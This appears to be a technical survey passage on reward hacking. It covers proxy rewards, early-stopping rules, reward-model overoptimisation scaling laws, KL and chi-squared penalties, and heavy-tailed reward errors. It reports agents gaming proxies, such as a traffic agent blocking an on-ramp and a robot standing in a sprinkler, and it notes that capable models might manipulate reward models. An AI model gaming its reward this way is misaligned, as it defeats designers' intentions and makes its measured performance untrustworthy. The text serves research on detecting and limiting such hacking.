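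The paper also proves that exploitation implies hacking. If a faulty model ranks two policies wrongly, some other reward also ranks them wrongly in the true environment. This adds little, because the negative of the true reward always ranks them wrongly. It is more informative that hacking does not imply exploitation. For example, an agent might have to always take one action or always take the other, with a reward that depends only on the action. A wrong reward can then reverse the ranking of the two policies, but a wrong model cannot, because their returns do not depend on which states follow.

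Non-trivial, non-equivalent unhackable proxies exist on almost any finite set of policies, but this guarantee also does not extend to models. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one action that earns 1 and another that earns 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so only in the first state. These policies rank in the same order under every transition rule, so no two models can be unexploitable without being equivalent.

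No model error can cause a reversal in the counterexample, though the paper presents the result as bad news. The counterexample shows that a theorem about the existence of proxies does not transfer to models, but not that a faulty model is dangerous on a finite set of policies.

### Disagreement on both sides

Since an imperfect model is almost always exploitable, the paper introduces a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that π scores more than ε higher than π′ under the first model and more than ε lower under the second. Skalse and colleagues instead suggest applying the threshold only to the true return.

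The same definition applies to the proxies in the running example. For each proxy, the last column of the table gives the smallest ε at which two-sided disagreement no longer counts, and the other columns give the largest permitted loss. All values are per step.

| Proxy | Permitted loss, three options only | Permitted loss, all mixtures | Two-sided disagreement, all mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
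| B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 0 |

For proxy A, the widest two-sided disagreement is between "always x" and "always y", which the two rewards rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of 1. For proxy B, it is between "always y" and an even mixture of x and z, and each margin is 4. Proxy B is therefore the safest of the four when the agent can choose only among the three options, but it is worse than proxy A by both measures when mixtures are included.

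The two-sided measure works better for comparing models of the environment than for comparing rewards. Two models use the same reward function, so their returns have the same units, but the units of a proxy reward are arbitrary. If the designers multiplied all of proxy A's rewards by 100, its policy ordering would stay the same, but the two-sided disagreement would rise from 1 to almost 1.9. Dividing the rewards by 100 would reduce it to below 0.02. The largest permitted loss stays at 1.9 in both cases, so it is the better measure for comparing proxies.

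### The safe horizon

Errors in a model accumulate as the agent plans further ahead. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, describes roughly how many steps matter to the agent. To measure the model's error, take the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each next state, add them up and halve the total. Let δ be the largest result for any state and action. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the two models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if the effective horizon is at most

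H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and a model error of δ = 0.001, the square root is about 20.02. The safe horizon is then about 10.6 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.905. A simpler but slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here. As the error approaches 0, the safe horizon grows without limit. At the maximum error of 1, it shrinks to 1 + ε, so the agent can safely plan for little more than one step.

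The proof starts from the simulation lemma, a standard bound on how far a policy's return under a model can be from its true return. The original version allows the model to misplace a further share δ of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than the total probability. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, it permits an error of 45, although no return can exceed 10. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. After t steps, this share is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Writing h for the effective horizon, they obtain a maximum error of

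B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ),

which is about 8.2 in the same case.

If two policies were ε-exploitable, the errors in their returns would add up to more than 2ε. Neither error can exceed B, so this is impossible when B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

The formula is exact in the worst case. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a state where it can never earn anything again. In reality, one action is safe and the other leads to the fall with probability 0.001, but the agent's model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of about 10.6, the true return of always taking the safe action is 0.1 higher than that of always taking the risky one. In the model, the difference is the same size but favors the risky action. At an effective horizon of 20, the difference is about 0.37.

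Typical errors can do much less damage than the bound allows. The paper compares the bound with actual disagreements in a three-state environment at γ = 0.9, using two models found by a computer search over random models. The first had an error δ of 0.81, and its largest two-sided disagreement was 0.66, compared with a bound of 8.79. The second had an error of 0.64, and its largest two-sided disagreement was 4.35, compared with a bound of 8.52. These comparisons cover only policies that use the same action probabilities in every state, so the disagreements over all policies could be larger. The model with the smaller error produced the larger disagreement, so δ alone is a poor guide to how much damage an error can do.

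The safe horizon depends on whether ε stays fixed or grows with the maximum possible return. With ε fixed at 0.1, reducing the model error from 0.001 to 0.00001 extends the safe horizon only from about 10.6 to 101 steps. If the designer tolerates disagreements of up to 1% of the maximum possible return, the same reduction extends it from about 11 to 1,011 steps. A fixed ε is appropriate if a given loss is equally serious over any horizon, and a percentage is appropriate if the loss matters only as a proportion of the maximum possible return.

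A model within its safe horizon can also cause a true loss greater than ε, because the two-sided definition excludes cases in which the model rates the policies almost equally. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy under the model loses at most 2B in reality, which is 0.2 in the worked example. This limit comes from the accuracy of the model's returns, not from the absence of ε-exploitation. A model in which actions have no effect might rate all policies equally and would then never be ε-exploitable, however much its user could lose. Lobel and Parr argue for an order-based notion of safety, but their positive guarantee depends on a size-based bound.

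### Which criterion implies which

The following table assumes a non-trivial true reward, a fixed finite environment and an agent that can choose any stochastic policy. "Relative" losses are fractions of the gap between the best and worst true returns.

| Property of the proxy | Further property | Does it follow? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy ordering | No reversals and no permitted loss | Yes | The two rewards agree on every comparison |
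| Same policy ordering | STARC distance of 0 | Yes, and conversely | STARC ignores exactly the differences that do not affect the ordering |
| No reversals | Same policy ordering | Only if the proxy is not trivial | The constant proxy |
| No reversals | Small regret for every best policy under the proxy | Only if the proxy is not trivial | The constant proxy, with a regret of up to 10 |
| No regret for any best policy under the proxy | No reversals | No | Proxy B |
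| Small regret for every best policy under the proxy | Small permitted loss | No | Proxy B, with a regret of 0 and a permitted loss of 8 |
| Small permitted loss | Small regret for every best policy under the proxy | Yes | Moving from the truly best policy to the proxy's best is permitted |
| Small permitted loss | No reversals | No | The proxy (10, 8.99, 0) |
| Small STARC distance | Small relative permitted loss | Yes, and conversely, up to constant factors | STARC is sound and complete |
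| Small EPIC distance | Small relative permitted loss | No | Two rooms with large rewards that depend only on a coin toss |
| Small reward error | Small permitted loss | Yes | The loss per step is at most twice the error |
| Small permitted loss | Small reward error | No | The doubled true reward (20, 18, 0), with no loss but an error of 10 |
| Small permitted loss | Small two-sided disagreement | Yes | The disagreement includes a true loss of at least the same size |
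| Small two-sided disagreement | Small permitted loss | No | The constant proxy, with values of 0 and 10 |

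## Criteria that depend on how far the proxy is optimised

A proxy such as A can be good enough under weak optimisation but not under strong optimisation. An agent that starts by choosing x, y and z with equal probability first learns to avoid z, which raises its true return. Later it learns to prefer y to x, which brings a much smaller gain in proxy return and lowers the true return.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

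Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern using the polytope of visit counts. They consider steepest ascent, in which the visit counts always move in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, and they expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path. Inside the polytope, nothing restricts this path, so it is a straight line in the proxy's direction. The true return rises along this line as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. This angle is a STARC distance.

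At the boundary of the polytope, some visit count has reached zero and cannot fall further, so the path has to turn. It then follows the boundary in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising. The path turns again at other parts of the boundary. The proxy return never rises faster after a turn than before it, so the angle between the path and the proxy's direction grows. A fall in true return therefore becomes more likely as training continues.

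In the running example, the equal mixture of x, y and z has a true return of 6.33. Ascent on proxy A shifts probability from z to x and y, with slightly more going to y. The path meets the edge of the triangle at 47% x and 53% y, where the true return is 9.47. From there, the agent can raise the proxy return only by moving along the edge towards y, which lowers the true return to 9.

Ascent on proxy B reaches the same edge at 91% x and 9% y, where the true return is 9.91. It then turns towards x, so the true return rises to 10. Ascent on proxy C moves towards z from the start, and the true return falls immediately.

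Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true return rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly. They carried out 30,400 runs in small grids, random environments and tree-shaped environments. They drew pairs of rewards at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and built ten proxies at increasing distances from it. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the runs. This share depends on how they generated the proxies, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is for rewards that people write or learn from data.

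### A rule for stopping early

Suppose that the designers do not know the true reward but do know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. If a training step moves the visit counts at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy return rises by ‖R‖ cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy after removing everything that does not affect the policy ordering. In the worst case, the true reward leans away from the step by a further θ, so the angle between them is φ + θ. The true return can fall only if this angle exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The designers should therefore stop before the first step for which

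(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < ‖R‖ sin θ.

They can calculate both sides without knowing the true reward. The slope on the left never increases during steepest ascent, so every later step would also carry a risk for some possible true reward.

For proxy A, θ is 10.4 degrees and ‖R‖ is 7.79, so the threshold is 1.41. The slope is 7.79 on the way to the edge but only 0.71 along it, and the rule stops the agent at the edge, with a true return of 9.47 instead of 9. For proxy B, the threshold is 5.93 and the slope along the edge is 6.36, so the agent may continue to the best policy. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round and would leave an agent with proxy A at the equal mixture. The paper's formal statement of the rule is correct.)

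Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but the argument works only up to 90 degrees. Proxy C is at 170.1 degrees, where the sine is small again, so the threshold would be about 1.5 and the rule would let the agent go all the way to z. But when θ exceeds 90 degrees, even the first step is unsafe.

The paper also gives a regret bound. If both rewards have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the regret is at most

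D − m cos θ,

where D is the largest distance between any two policies' visit counts and m is the distance between the agent's first and last policies. The first term limits how much the agent could gain in total, and the second is meant to be what it has already gained. At the stopping point for proxy A, the bound allows a loss of 7.9 per step on the original scale, while the actual loss is 0.53.

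The proof treats the whole distance m as a straight move in the proxy's direction, which is correct only until the first turn. After that, the bound can fail. If the true reward were (10, 0, 0), an agent that optimised proxy A all the way to y would lose 10, but the formula gives a maximum loss of about 8.8.

In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true return. On average, though, stopping early lost about 10% of the true return in random environments, 20% in trees, 30% to 41% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff. The median loss in random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss there. In every type of environment, stopping early increased the true return in some runs. The rule loses return because it protects against every reward within the angle θ. Optimising just past the stopping point would lower the true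 return under a few of these rewards but raise it under most of the others.

The guarantee also depends on θ being large enough. If the designers believed that proxy A was within 5 degrees of the true reward, the threshold would be 0.68, and the agent would continue to y as if there were no rule. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that an underestimate can lead to as large a drop as unrestricted optimisation. An overestimate (up to 90 degrees) is safe but can waste reward. With proxy B, an estimate above about 55 degrees would stop the agent at 9.91 instead of 10. The researchers could calculate the angle because they had generated both rewards, but designers would have to estimate it. The paper suggests that designers could also use the stopping point to judge when they need more information about the true reward.

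### Over-optimisation in language models

A language model responding to a single prompt is much like the agent in the running example, except that its options are all the responses it could write. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then use its score as the proxy. The base policy is the language model before it is optimised for this score. A simple way to optimise the score is best-of-n, which means sampling n responses from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest score.

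*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. The base policy produces each of the first two 49% of the time, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The third has an acceptability of 0.4 and appears only 2% of the time, but the proxy scores it highest. The proxy ranks the two common responses correctly, so best-of-n raises the average acceptability from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four. With 50 samples, the rare response appears in 64% of batches and is selected whenever it does, so the average drops to 0.58.

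Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used "gold" scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised against these proxies by best-of-n or reinforcement learning and tracked the gold score.

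They measured how far a policy π had moved from the base policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the responses that π produces. It is 0 if the policies are identical. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times further out. After choosing the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, Gao and colleagues checked it with up to 60,000 and found that it still held. Larger proxy models had a smaller β for both methods, so their gold scores held up better under strong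 optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

These curves suggest a criterion based on distance, under which a proxy is good enough up to the peak. But where the peak falls depends on the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. They also warn against extrapolating to more capable models, which might actively manipulate the proxy.

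### Relaxing the penalty for leaving the base policy

Developers often limit over-optimisation by penalising the proxy return by λ times the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. The policy that maximises this penalised return multiplies each response's base probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's proxy score, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A smaller λ allows the policy to move further from the base policy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score that the policy achieved at a given KL divergence.

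*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the loss from using a proxy. It compares two policies trained with the same penalty weight λ, one on the proxy and the other on the true reward. If the proxy overrates a response by e, the proxy-trained policy multiplies that response's weight by an extra factor of exp(e/λ). With an error of 1, this factor is 1.2 at λ = 5 but 7.4 at λ = 0.5. The paper concludes that the loss grows as the errors get larger and as the penalty is relaxed.

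The table shows the same calculation for the running example, with an equal mixture of x, y and z as the base policy. Each entry is the true return after optimising the reward in the column heading.

| λ | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| 5 | 8.89 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 9.34 | 9.92 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9.73 | 9.27 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
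| 0.5 | 9.88 | 9.12 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

For proxy A, the loss relative to optimising the true reward grows from 0.09 to 0.76 as λ falls. But the true return still rises between λ = 5 and λ = 2, so a growing loss does not mean that further optimisation lowers the true return. The loss also does not always grow. At λ = 2, optimising proxy B gives a higher true return than optimising the true reward, because B exaggerates the advantage of x over y and so pushes the policy harder towards x. The formula is correct, but the paper's general conclusion holds only for some kinds of error.

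Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models reduces the loss at a rate of 1/√n if the models' errors average to zero. The result does not cover mistakes that all the models share, such as overrating long answers. All these results describe the exact optimum of the penalised objective. In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to that optimum, but two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it. The formula therefore does not directly predict the loss of a model trained with either algorithm.

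A limit on KL divergence can also fail if the proxy occasionally gives extreme scores. Shifting a share p of the probability to responses whose base probability is q adds roughly p · log(p/q) to the divergence. If p is 1% and q is one in a trillion, this is only about 0.2. If such responses have a proxy score of a million, the shift adds 10,000 to the average score, whether or not they are any good. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) states more generally that when the scores are heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are not rare enough, the average proxy score can be arbitrarily high even under a very tight KL limit. The paper limits the inflation of the proxy score by replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large shifts towards rare responses more heavily. This does not guarantee that the true return rises.

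Even with well-behaved scores, a policy's distance from the base policy does not measure how dangerous the change is. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a large change may lead to responses that the proxy judges correctly, while a small one may concentrate on a flaw in the proxy close to the base policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can move without correcting the proxy. It also notes that some recent large-scale training uses no KL penalty.

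### What the scaling laws can and cannot show

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the gold scores, but they could not find a clean formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the KL budget is K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

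√min(log M, K).

They model the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of N draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the gain can grow no faster than the square root of log M. Increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises this limit by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to log M.

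Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Without noise in the preferences, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy model, however, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so this experiment does not settle the formula's exact form. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

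The theorem also limits only the gain and does not identify the budget at which the true return starts to fall. The proof that the limit is achievable uses a proxy that assigns each response its expected true reward given the data. Optimising this proxy never lowers the expected true return, however large the budget, so raising the budget above log M brings no further gain in this model but does no harm. Optimising a real reward model can lower the true return because the model makes errors that this ideal proxy does not.

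*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows, through experiments on creative writing, how much can depend on the setting. Language models judged pairs of stories, and policies learned from their choices. A larger judge, trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories, provided the gold ratings. Reducing the coefficient of the divergence penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 points. The experiment did not identify a safe limit on divergence.

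A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories was also a poor guide to its value in training. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered directly, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the reasoning judges produced policies with lower peak ratings. The two types of judge had learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the lower peaks. Among the reasoning judges, an intermediate version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

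The effect of the policy's size is equally unsettled. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a small and a large policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues, using a reasoning judge, found that their largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps, a medium-sized one after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of the 460-step run. Both results could hold, because a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. A number of steps that is safe for one policy may still be too many for a larger one.

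In both studies, the gold score comes from another learned model, which may itself have flaws. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge matched readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, but they did not check its ratings of machine-written stories against human opinion. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak rating began with the same line. A different model compared the best policies from the two types of judge and picked those trained by direct-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, so the ranking may partly depend on the choice of gold judge.

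## Criteria based on agreement under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the base policy to define what counts as a reasonable proxy and when optimising that proxy has gone wrong. KL penalties use it only to measure how far training has moved the policy.

### Two requirements for a definition

Laidlaw and colleagues start from two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. First, the definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the task. Optimising the negative of the true reward lowers the true return, but this does not count as reward hacking because the negative was never a reasonable proxy. Second, the definition needs a threshold for the true return, because an agent that ends up with a mediocre policy has not necessarily hacked its reward.

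The base policy meets both requirements. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. A reward is therefore an r-correlated proxy if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

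This definition is much more permissive than unhackability, which a single reversal anywhere violates. It compares the base policy only with the proxy's best policies, and allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on behaviour the base policy never produces. It also applies to learned rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance there, the correlation is at least 0.9.

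In the running example, the verdict on each proxy changes with the base policy.

| Base policy | Its true return | Correlation of A | Correlation of B | Correlation of C | Hackable proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z equally often | 6.33 | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.99 | None |
| 98% x, 1% y, 1% z | 9.89 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.98 | A |
| x and y equally often, never z | 9.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 | C |

When the base policy chooses uniformly, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards that STARC uses. C does not qualify as a proxy. A and B are both safe to optimise, because optimising A means always choosing y, optimising B means always choosing x, and both earn more than the base policy's 6.33. With the better base policy in the second row, A becomes hackable because always choosing y earns only 9, which is less than the base policy earns. This happens even though the proxy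 has not changed and the loss is less than 1.

The last row is more worrying. Proxy A no longer qualifies, because it ranks x and y in the wrong order and the base policy supplies no other evidence. Proxy C has a perfect correlation, yet optimising it leads to z, the worst outcome. The definition classifies C as hackable, but a designer who could check only the correlation would reject A and accept C.

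### A lower bound on the true gain

A correlation alone does not make a proxy safe to optimise, but it does limit how much can go wrong near the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between visit counts, scaled so that each policy's counts add up to one:

χ² = Σ (F(s, a) − F₀(s, a))² / F₀(s, a),

where F belongs to the new policy and F₀ to the base policy. Let σ_R and σ_P be the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

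(true gain)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy. The first term in the brackets is the gain the designers can observe. The second is the largest part of that gain that could be spurious. It grows as the policy moves away from the base policy, and it is zero if the correlation is perfect.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. It then splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy, so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy gain. The rest of the proxy gain is r times the true gain.

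A weaker correlation lowers the upper limit on the guaranteed gain, despite the factor 1/r. The guaranteed gain is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and this multiplier is 0.82 for a correlation of 0.98 and 0.05 for a correlation of 0.1.

With the uniform base policy, always choosing y under proxy A guarantees a true gain of at least 2.56, and the actual gain is 2.67. Always choosing x under proxy B guarantees at least 2.30, and the actual gain is 3.67. In this environment, the guarantee is positive exactly when the proxy gain per unit of distance from the base policy exceeds the threshold in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. Their rule applies to each step of training, while the guarantee applies to the whole move from the base policy.

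Designers can turn the bound into a training objective by maximising

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²).

For proxy A, the best policy under this objective chooses x 33% of the time and y 67% of the time. This policy's true return is 9.33, compared with 9 when the agent optimises A without a penalty. For proxy B, the agent still always chooses x and earns a true return of 10.

The base policy has a bound of 0, so if r is correct, a policy that truly maximises the objective cannot be worse than the base policy. But it may not be any better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but no policy has a positive bound.

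Such cases can arise because the correlation also counts rewards that the agent cannot influence. In the two-room example where EPIC fails, a coin toss decides most of the reward, and the true reward and the proxy differ only in which button earns an extra 1. If the base policy presses buttons at random, the correlation is 0.99995, even though the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. For an agent that always presses the right button, the bound still allows a loss of 0.5 per step, which is exactly what the agent loses. How reassuring a high correlation is therefore depends on how much of the reward the agent controls.

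The guarantee is also weak when the base policy is poor, because a policy that beats it may still be far from the best one. If a policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound does not apply, so the guarantee does not help a designer who wants the agent to discover new strategies.

### Why visit counts and χ² divergence

Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between the two policies' action choices. Laidlaw and colleagues change both parts of this penalty.

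Small changes in action choices can add up to large changes in where the agent spends its time. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and, at each step, has a 1% chance of falling permanently into a bad one. With γ = 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in the good state. If the chance doubles to 2%, this share drops to 34%. The average KL divergence between the action choices is about 0.001, while the KL divergence between the visit counts is more than 40 times as large.

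Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that penalising action choices cannot give a general guarantee. They add two states where the agent's actions make no difference and the two rewards agree, which produces the required correlation. In the states the agent can influence, the rewards are opposite. For a broad class of divergences, including KL and χ², and any penalty strength fixed in advance, some environment of this kind has a policy that improves the penalised proxy return but lowers the true return.

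For a language model that answers a single prompt, the distinction disappears, because the response is the only action and does not affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter once developers train models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

The choice of χ² over KL divergence matters for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose the base policy chooses z once in a thousand steps and otherwise splits its choices evenly between x and y. Proxy C then has a correlation of 0.43 with the true reward. Switching to "always z" makes z a thousand times as frequent. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of this ratio and is only 6.9, while the χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself and is 999. With the theorem's value of λ = 0.54, the χ² penalty is about 17.1, which exceeds the proxy gain of 10.5. A KL penalty with the same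 coefficient would be about 3.7, and the agent would still prefer "always z" to the base policy. A larger KL coefficient could prevent this, but it would also hold back harmless improvements.

### Results in five environments

The χ² divergence between visit counts is hard to calculate directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Its output estimates how much more often the new policy visits a given state and action, and the training algorithm subtracts a corresponding penalty from the proxy reward. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

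They tested it in five settings:

- In a traffic simulation, the true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is average speed. An agent that optimises the proxy blocks an on-ramp so that cars on the highway can keep moving fast.
- In a pandemic simulation, the agent sets the level of restrictions, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In a simulation of diabetes patients, the agent doses insulin. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
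- A language model with 1.4 billion parameters optimises a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

In each setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty gave a lower true return than the base policy. The table gives median true returns over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

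| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, action choices | χ², visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The clearest result is for glucose, where penalising action choices prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy, while penalising visit counts recovered most of the possible gain. The case for χ² over KL is weaker when both are applied to visit counts. In the pandemic simulation, KL did slightly better (−10.24 against −10.68).

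For the language model, χ² was mainly better because it was easier to tune. It beat the base policy at every tested coefficient across a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two coefficients, about a factor of three apart. The true reward here is again a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that the policy could hack it too.

These results show what the penalties can achieve with a well-chosen coefficient. The researchers chose each coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually cannot do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gave the same advantage to the penalty methods it used as baselines. The choice of coefficient matters a great deal. In the traffic simulation, reducing the best χ² coefficient to a quarter of its value brought the median back down to −54.

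In theory, a stronger penalty should keep the agent closer to the base policy, but in the glucose simulation the median return at the largest χ² coefficient was −113, well below the base policy's −72.6. The training algorithm evidently did not find the best policy for the penalised objective, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to the resulting policy.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine in more detail how rare, extreme proxy scores can undermine a KL penalty. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

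To prove that heavy-tailed proxy scores can make any KL limit ineffective, Kwa and colleagues pick a high threshold t and increase the base policy's total probability of scores above t to c/t. This raises the average score by at least about c. Suppose the base policy's probability of a score above t is 1/t³, t is a million, and c is 100. The new policy then produces such scores once in 10,000 responses, and its average score is at least about 100 higher, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.003. A higher threshold would make the divergence even smaller.

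If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy has almost the same true return, even as the proxy return rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Limiting the χ² divergence helps, because it is about 10 billion for the policy in this example, but measuring KL between visit counts instead of action choices does not. More generally, the average proxy score can rise by at most σ_P√χ². For the heaviest tails, σ_P is infinite, so this bound gives no protection and the correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not exist.

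The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy return and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They see a greater danger when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the agent can then raise its proxy return by making rare hacks more extreme. Capping the proxy reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

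Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of the true reward. In that case, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true return grow without limit, provided that the true reward itself has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the errors to average to zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider true rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Among responses with very high proxy scores, nearly all then owe their scores to a large error, and their average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among these responses the ones with true rewards near 1 need the smallest error, so they dominate.)

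In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same argument, one participant argues that errors will not be independent of the true reward, so the result depends mainly on how good the outcomes with extremely high errors are. This commenter sees little reason to expect them to be good. Another, who expects both errors and true rewards to be heavy-tailed, replies that theory predicts almost nothing without independence.

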